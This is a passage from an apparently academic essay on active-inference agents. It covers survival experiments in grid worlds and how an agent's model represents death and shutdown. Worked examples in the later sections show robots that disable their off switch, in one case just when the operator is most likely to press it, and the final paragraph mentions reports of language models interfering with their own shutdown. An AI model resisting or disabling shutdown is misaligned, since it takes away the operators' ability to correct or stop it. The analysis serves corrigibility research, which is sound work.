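With the ordinary gauge, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the oxygen is at 1. Precision routing gives oxygen the better gauge, because the agent expects that reserve to be a third full, compared with 40 per cent for water and 50 per cent for food. This reduces the chance that the drink is fatal to 2 per cent. But if the agent were slightly thirstier, with water at 3, routing would give the extra precision to the water gauge instead, and the same oxygen reading would leave a 15 per cent chance that the drink is fatal. Routing can therefore make an agent less sure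 of its oxygen just when thirst is drawing it into the water.

With preference reweighting, water has a log preference of 11 and food has 10. The pull towards the water is the same whether the agent's oxygen is at 3 or at 1. If the agent goes in and survives, its water rises to about 6 and its food falls to 4, so the preferences become about 9 for water and 11 for food. The agent then leaves the water for food, and its oxygen recovers. If its food had started at 9, water would still have the stronger pull after the first drink, and a second drink would suffocate it. Preference reweighting protects oxygen only when some other need gets the agent back onto land.

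### How long the agents lived

Grimbly and colleagues ran each version on eleven layouts of the grid with eight random seeds per layout. Every run had 20 episodes of up to 120 steps.

| Version | Average share of the episode survived | Steps | Change from the baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with neither mechanism | 0.56 | 67 | |
| Preference reweighting | 0.67 | 80 | −0.06 to +0.27 |
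| Precision routing | 0.83 | 100 | +0.12 to +0.44 |
| Both | 0.94 | 113 | +0.18 to +0.56 |

Precision routing clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether preference reweighting alone did. Reweighting alone raised survival by 0.36 on the five layouts where the baseline did worst and reduced it by 0.11 on the other six. Grimbly and colleagues suspected that it commits the agent too strongly to one need, and that this helps only an agent that is already failing.

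They tested this on 72 new layouts, with the analysis fixed in advance, and did not find the pattern again. Preference reweighting changed survival by −0.008, indistinguishable from zero, on the hardest third of the layouts and raised it by 0.19 on the easiest third. Across all 72 layouts, each mechanism helped on average, and combining them helped by more than the sum of their separate effects.

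Stronger preferences may have done nothing on the hardest layouts because the agents didn't plan far enough ahead to reach a tile they needed. In the runs used to rank the layouts, the baseline agent survived only ten steps on 51 of the 72. Grimbly and colleagues don't say which need killed it, but a full reserve of food or water lasts exactly ten steps, so most of these agents probably never reached one of the two tiles. If an agent plans three steps ahead and the water is five steps away, none of its plans ends at the water, and a stronger preference for water won't help.

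Among survivors, preference reweighting also kept the most endangered reserve further from its floor, by 5 per cent of that reserve's range. The effect of precision routing was too small to distinguish from zero, but with both mechanisms the gain was 11 per cent. Agents with reweighted preferences experienced fewer levels of hunger, thirst and oxygen, however, so they learned to read their gauges well at those levels and knew little about the rest. A robot that always keeps its battery nearly full could similarly have trouble interpreting a low reading when an accident drains it.

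### Attention, maps and planning horizons

A companion study, *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the benefit of precision routing arises in planning, rather than from better data. On six of the layouts, survival rose by 0.33 when the agent acted as if the chosen gauge were more reliable, even though the gauge itself stayed the same.

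Suppose an agent prefers a reading of "full" on its thirst gauge to every other reading by a fixed amount. If it assigns the gauge a reliability of 0.90, the probability of a "full" reading is 0.90 under a plan that fills the reserve and 0.02 under a plan that leaves it empty. With a reliability of 0.57, which unattended gauges have in this study, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.09. The difference between the plans is 0.88 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so trusting the gauge nearly doubles the weight of thirst in the decision, much as strengthening the preference would.

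The experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers removed the sharper reliability from planning but kept it in perception, survival fell by 20 percentage points. Among agents whose initial beliefs were so rigid that new readings hardly changed them, survival fell from 90.5% to 2.3%.

In this study the agent also had to learn what it would find on each square, and only hunger and thirst could kill it. It counted as surviving if it lasted all 60 steps. Over eleven layouts with 32 seeds each, agents that spread attention evenly survived 20 per cent of episodes, and agents that attended to the most urgent need survived 41 per cent. Attending to the least urgent need was worse than spreading attention evenly. On easy layouts, where hunger was nearly always the main threat, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that switched between needs.

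A more accurate world model made at least as much difference. A planner given the true model survived about 66 per cent of episodes. In a separate test, food could turn to poison as the agent stepped onto it, which made a learned map unreliable. At a probability of 2 per cent, agents that attended to urgent needs survived 56 per cent of episodes, and those that attended to all needs evenly survived 22 per cent. At 10 per cent, survival fell to 8 and 4 per cent respectively.

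Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable. Every agent died on the layouts where food or water was six steps from the start. The paper describes reserves that run from 0 to 5 and fall by one per step, so even a full reserve runs out before a six-step journey ends. On one easier layout, extending the plans from three steps to four saved the evenly attending agent if it had the true model but not if it had to learn one. This is weak evidence about the effect of planning further ahead, because the four-step results come from a single seed and ten episodes.

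Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference*, varied the planning horizon more directly, in a simpler world. At each step their agent either eats or waits. Food grows back only when the agent waits, and the agent strongly prefers to be full. With three-step plans, agents that couldn't learn starved, some because they hardly ate and others because they ate until the food was gone. Agents that learned what their actions did were soon surviving all ten steps of a run by alternating between eating and waiting, although this meant they were never full for long.

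When agents planned only one step ahead, those that couldn't learn died almost at once, while learners managed a short-lived strategy. Albarracin and colleagues also gave non-learning agents an equally strong preference for having food left in the world. These agents stopped eating as food became scarce, and most died quickly. The results are averages over ten agents in very short runs. The paper is also unclear about whether the non-learners in the main comparison had a hand-written model or a random one, so their deaths may show only that a random model is dangerous.

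### What kept the agents alive

In all four studies, the agents that died used the same kind of free-energy objective as the ones that lived, so the differences in how long they survived came from other things the researchers varied.

| Study | Preferences or set points | Accuracy of the model | Planning horizon | Reward-based agent for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimbly and colleagues, three lethal needs | Varied | Map given, gauge reliability varied | Three steps | None |
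| Grimbly and colleagues, attention study | Fixed | Learned or true | Three steps, four on one layout | None |
| Khan and Lowe | Varied | Learning on or off | Not varied | None |
| Albarracin and colleagues | Varied | Wrong, random or learned | One or three steps | None |

The evidence is best for how an agent reads its internal signals, since precision routing helped on both the original layouts and the 72 new ones. There is also good evidence that an accurate model helps. The set point had a large effect in Khan and Lowe's simulation, but they ran each version only ten times. The planning horizon probably matters a great deal, since an agent can't plan a trip longer than its horizon, but only the smallest experiments varied it.

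These comparisons can't show whether minimizing free energy worked better than another objective would have. Testing that would require a reward-based agent with the same map, gauges and horizon. Homeostatic reinforcement learning provides such agents by defining reward as a reduction in bodily deficits, but none of the four studies included one. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Bassett and colleagues, 2023) does compare active-inference agents with a form of reinforcement learning in a foraging task. But its new algorithm also plans how to learn, so any advantage it had could come from the extra planning.

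For the attention study, part of the question can be answered from the mathematics alone. According to its supplement, the researchers switched off the reward for information about hidden states. The planner then minimized the average surprise of future outcomes relative to its preferences, which is the same as maximizing the average log preference of those outcomes. A reinforcement-learning agent that planned with this log preference as its reward, the same beliefs and the same rule for picking actions would have made exactly the same choices and died in the same places.

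In the grid with three lethal needs, the score was expected preference plus expected information about the reserves. Only the information term distinguishes this score from an ordinary reward. All four versions of the agent had that term, so the experiment can't show whether it kept any of them alive.

There seem to be no robot tests from 2025 or 2026 in which an active-inference machine's survival was at stake. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) lists robotic uses of the theory such as estimating the state of a quadcopter and controlling industrial arms, but an arm on mains power doesn't have to find energy to keep running. Soft robotics comes closer in one respect, since *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) describes artificial systems with homeostatic internal states, though not as an application of active inference.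 Khan and Lowe plan to move their model to robots.

Running the three-needs experiment on robots would be expensive if the robots could really die, because the simulation ran 1,760 episodes for each version of the agent. Engineers could instead count a robot as dead when its battery falls to 20 per cent, which would leave it enough charge to drive home.

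## Death and the off switch in the agent's model

An experimenter may count a robot as dead at 20 per cent charge, but the robot will avoid that point only if its own model includes it. A planning agent responds to the end its model predicts, which may differ greatly from what would happen to its body. A designer can represent the end as a constant state, a disordered one, or an outcome with a low prior preference. An agent that minimizes surprise will tend to seek a constant end and avoid a disordered or unwanted one.

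### A constant, disorderly or unwanted end

Suppose a delivery robot gets one job an hour, equally likely to be in any of four buildings. Its model assigns each building the correct probability of 1/4, so an hour of work has an average surprise of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The robot can also shut itself down for good. The table gives three ways its model could represent each hour after shutdown. The last column is for a robot with the opposite aim, maximizing the entropy of what happens.

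| What the model says about shutdown | Average surprise per hour (nats) | Entropy per hour (nats) | Robot that minimizes surprise | Robot that maximizes entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank reading, predicted with certainty | 0 | 0 | Shuts down | Keeps working |
| Disorder, with 1,000 equally likely readings | 6.91 | 6.91 | Keeps working | Shuts down |
| A blank reading with a prior preference of 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | Keeps working | Keeps working |

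If the robot's model represents being off as a constant blank reading, the robot avoids 1.39 nats of surprise for every hour it doesn't work, so shutdown is its dark room. Leaving shutdown out of the model has much the same effect, because surprise stops accumulating once the robot is off. For the same reason, SMiRL agents could gain by ending a game of Tetris early.

The robot that expects disorder would shut down if an engineer corrected its model to predict that a robot in a cupboard stays as it is. A low preference for a blank reading doesn't depend on that prediction. A robot with this preference can be certain that the reading will be blank and still assign it 6.91 nats of surprise, because it measures surprise against its preferences.

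A robot that is off makes no observations, so it uses these figures only when planning beforehand. It can't learn from its own death that its model was wrong. The designer therefore has to choose how the model represents death, and can choose a representation that makes the robot behave well even if it is inaccurate.

### The price of dying

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tested how much this choice matters. Its active-inference agent moved around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent lost one unit of energy per step, gained 15 when it reached a source that had food, and could store up to 30. It could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. It preferred all states equally except zero energy, which had a preference of one in a million.

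A dead agent stays dead, so the expected free energy of dying is the sum over all later steps, discounted by 1 per cent per step. This makes the total 100 times the value for a single dead step. If the agent's preference for being dead is one in a million, each step adds 13.8 nats before discounting, so the total should be about 1,382 nats. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared this value with two lower ones.

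| Price of dying (nats) | Preference for being dead that the price implies | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, the same as for any other state | Random and self-destructive |
| 100 | 0.37 | Avoids death and still explores |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Lives long but hardly explores |

When the penalty for death was zero, the agent ranked being nearly dead above being full of energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe it as "rewarded for starving". One likely reason is that the agent is penalized for every step it spends alive away from the food sources, because it can't see whether they have food, and death ends these penalties. The effect appeared only in agents that chose their actions partly at random. Agents that nearly always took their best plan behaved almost identically at all three settings of the death penalty.

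For their main experiments, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a penalty of 100 for death because the agent then both survived and explored. That contradicts the preference of one in a million in the same agent's risk term. How strongly the agent avoided death thus depended partly on a number its designers chose by looking at how it behaved. Even with that penalty, its average lifespan ranged from 539 steps when it acted most randomly to 4,883 when least randomly, and the longest-lived agents spent 99.8 per cent of their time on a single food source.

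### Agents that keep their options open

The same experiments included an agent with no preference against death. It follows the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed as an alternative to maximizing reward. The agent tries to keep as wide a variety of actions and states ahead of it as it can. The value of a state is

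V = E[Σ γ^t (α H(action) + β H(next state))]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is at step t, and the second measures how uncertain the result of that action is. α and β weight the two entropies, and γ is the discount factor. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so both entropies are zero from then on. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that this gives the agent a survival instinct without anyone specifying one.

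Their simulations support this. A simulated mouse ran from a cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture to reach food when close to starving. It often led the cat around an obstacle first, leaving the food unguarded. When balancing a pole on a cart, their agent swung the pole from side to side, while an agent rewarded for each step alive held it nearly upright. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active-inference agent that lived about as long.

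Alex Kiefer, of the active-inference company VERSES, objects to the treatment of death in these simulations. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, he argues that real death breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The body decays towards thermal equilibrium, which has much higher entropy than life. Other things being equal, an agent that wants entropy should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer thinks such an agent avoids death only if its model already separates it from its environment, which amounts to a "sense of self".

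Under the value formula, whether an agent should choose death can depend on β, the weight it gives to the entropy of states. Suppose an agent can always choose freely among five moves, each with only one possible result. Staying alive is worth ln 5 = 1.61 nats per step, or 161 nats in total with a discount of 1 per cent per step. If death leads to 1,000 equally likely states at every step, it is worth 691 nats to an agent that counts the entropy of states fully (β = 1), so that agent should choose to die. An agent that counts only its own actions (β = 0) assigns death a value of zero, however much disorder follows, and should stay alive.

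Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Kiefer's paper and give the designers' answer. A dead agent has only one action left, so it can't add any more variety to its paths, and the principle counts against any plan that leads to death. They don't discuss the physical entropy of a decaying body. Their simulations use β = 0, as do most of those by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, so this entropy would not affect the agent's choices anyway. The answer is therefore consistent, but giving it means accepting much of Kiefer's point, because a designer must first decide which events count as the agent's actions and stipulate that a dead agent has only one.

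When the designers did give weight to the entropy of states, the agent became less careful. In one version of the pole experiment, the cart's motors sometimes failed in the right half of the track, which made the results of actions there less certain. The more the agent valued uncertain results, the more time it spent there, which could shorten its life considerably. In a grid with a room where moves had random results, agents that looked further ahead spent less time in that room, because they couldn't reliably get food from it. These simulations show an agent taking risks to gain entropy, but they treated death as a state without entropy, so they don't test whether the agent would seek a death with high entropy.

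Kiefer's description of death also fits an animal better than a machine with an off switch. A computer may sit unchanged for years after someone turns it off, so a constant state is the more accurate model of being off. Such a state also attracts an agent that minimizes surprise.

A low preference for death avoids this problem but makes active inference look more like ordinary reward maximization. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, an agent that minimizes discounted expected free energy, and whose only preference is against death, is equivalent to one that earns a reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 once dead.

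### Two robots with an off switch

In a constructed example, an operator will press a robot's off switch with probability 0.3 unless the robot disables the switch, in which case the robot will certainly stay on. The robot always knows whether it is on or off and has nothing to learn about its model, so expected free energy reduces to risk. One such robot has a prior preference of 0.001 for "off", and another has a preference of 0.3.

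| Preference for "off" | Plan | Expected surprise (nats) | Entropy of the forecast (nats) | Risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Leave the switch | 2.07 | 0.61 | 1.46 |
| 0.001 | Disable it | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | Leave the switch | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Disable it | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The robot with a preference of 0.001 disables the switch whether it minimizes risk or expected surprise. The other robot leaves the switch alone if it minimizes risk, because its forecast then matches its preferences exactly. If it minimizes expected surprise, it disables the switch, because its expected surprise is 0.36 with the switch disabled and 0.61 with the switch left alone.

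The difference comes from the entropy of the forecast, which is subtracted from expected surprise to give risk. For the robot with a preference of 0.3 for "off", being off has a surprise of 1.20 nats and being on has a surprise of 0.36. Average surprise is lowest if the robot is always on, just as someone guessing the colour of cards from a pack that is 70 per cent red does best by always guessing red. Subtracting the entropy lowers the risk of forecasts that leave the outcome uncertain, so the robot aims for the whole preferred mixture instead of the single most preferred outcome. With this term, the robot leaves the switch alone if its preference for "off" is above about 0.12. If the score were expected surprise alone, the preference would have to be above 0.5.

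This tolerance is fragile. Suppose the robot with a preference of 0.3 has done something alarming, and the operator is now 80 per cent likely to press the switch. Leaving the switch alone has a risk of 0.53 nats and disabling it has a risk of 0.36, so the robot disables the switch when the operator most needs it. Even in the original example, where leaving the switch alone has a risk of zero, a robot that chose plans at random, weighted by their scores, would disable it 41 per cent of the time.

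A robot could acquire the preference of 0.001 without anyone choosing it. Suppose it learns its preferences by counting outcomes, as the agents on the frozen lake did, and starts with a count of 1 each for "on" and "off". It records nothing while it is off, so it counts only the hours when it is running. After 998 hours of running, about six weeks in total, its preference for "off" is 1 in 1,000, even if its owner has turned it off every night. It would then disable the switch. The owner could prevent this by having the robot check the clock when it starts and add the missing hours to the count for "off".

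An agent that acts to keep many choices available would disable the switch too, because being switched off would take away all its other choices, even though nobody has given it any preference about being off. If it could choose freely among five moves for as long as it stayed on, staying on would have a value of 161 nats, and a 30 per cent chance of being switched off would reduce that value by about 48 nats. This agent picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, so the odds of its disabling the switch would be more than 10^20 to 1.

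### Whether language models fall under the argument

Developers first train a language model to lower its average surprise. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word in human-written text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual one more probable. Because the text is already written, training can reduce surprise only by changing the model. In active inference terms, this is perception without action.

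Such training doesn't make a model act to keep its inputs predictable. A model could make its input very easy to predict by writing the same word over and over, but this wouldn't improve its training score, which comes from predicting text that people wrote. The score doesn't penalize shutdown either, because after a shutdown there is no text to predict. A model may be able to write convincingly about machines that fear the off switch because it has learned how people write about them.

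Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* (2024) that this passivity separates generative AI from living things. An organism has to model and control how its actions affect what it senses, because its life depends on doing so. It also keeps testing its model by intervening in the world, which they consider essential for genuine understanding.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that the difference is one of degree. A language model's outputs already affect the world, for example when people publish its text or carry out plans it suggests. In 2023, it mostly lacked a way to perceive these effects. A chatbot could search the web, but the consequences of its answers rarely reached the training of the next model, which came about a year later. Kulveit and his co-authors expected developers to close this gap by training on text earlier models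 produced, on conversations with users, or continuously while the model was in use.

"Predictive Minds: LLMs as Atypical Active Inference Agents" predicts that language models would learn more about themselves if they could observe the effects of their actions. It compares them to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and finds herself on the screens by waving a hand. A model can't protect itself from being switched off unless it can tell which machine it is. The paper also predicts that this feedback loop would give models a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

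This last prediction needs more than a closed loop. Suppose a chatbot's curt answers lead most users to reply "OK". If its developers train it on these conversations, it gets better at predicting "OK", but ordinary prediction training doesn't reward the curt answers for making the replies predictable. Rewarding the model for low prediction error over whole conversations would. The developers could also favor curt answers unintentionally by testing several models, each on replies from its own users, and keeping the one that predicted best.

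Wang's experiments with household tasks suggest that rewarding prediction matters more than having the kind of loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The small language models in these experiments acted, read what happened and learned from the outcome, but they settled into predictable failure only when Wang also rewarded prediction.

Even if a closed loop did produce such a drive, the drive might not protect any particular model. Kulveit and colleagues require successive models to be similar enough to identify with one another, so what persists may be a whole line of models. An operator who replaced one model with its successor would then continue that line, much as a body continues when it replaces its cells.

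Friston's school still looks to bodies and surroundings for what language models lack. *Shared Worlds, Shared Minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) is subtitled "Toward Physically and Socially Embedded AI". *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) argues that minimizing expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own, but considers the objection that a model of autonomy may not be autonomous, and that real autonomy may require a material body. The objection bears on whether anything matters to the agent. The robot with a preference of 0.001 disables the switch whether or not anything matters to it, so the objection makes no difference to its operator.

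Since 2025, there have been reports of language models interfering with their own shutdown in tests. This behavior can be explained without free energy. A model trying to finish a task has the same reason to stay on as Omohundro's chess robot, and a model may also imitate stories in which machines resist shutdown. A free-energy explanation would need evidence that models still resist shutdown when they have no task left, and that they resist more when staying on would give them more predictable inputs.
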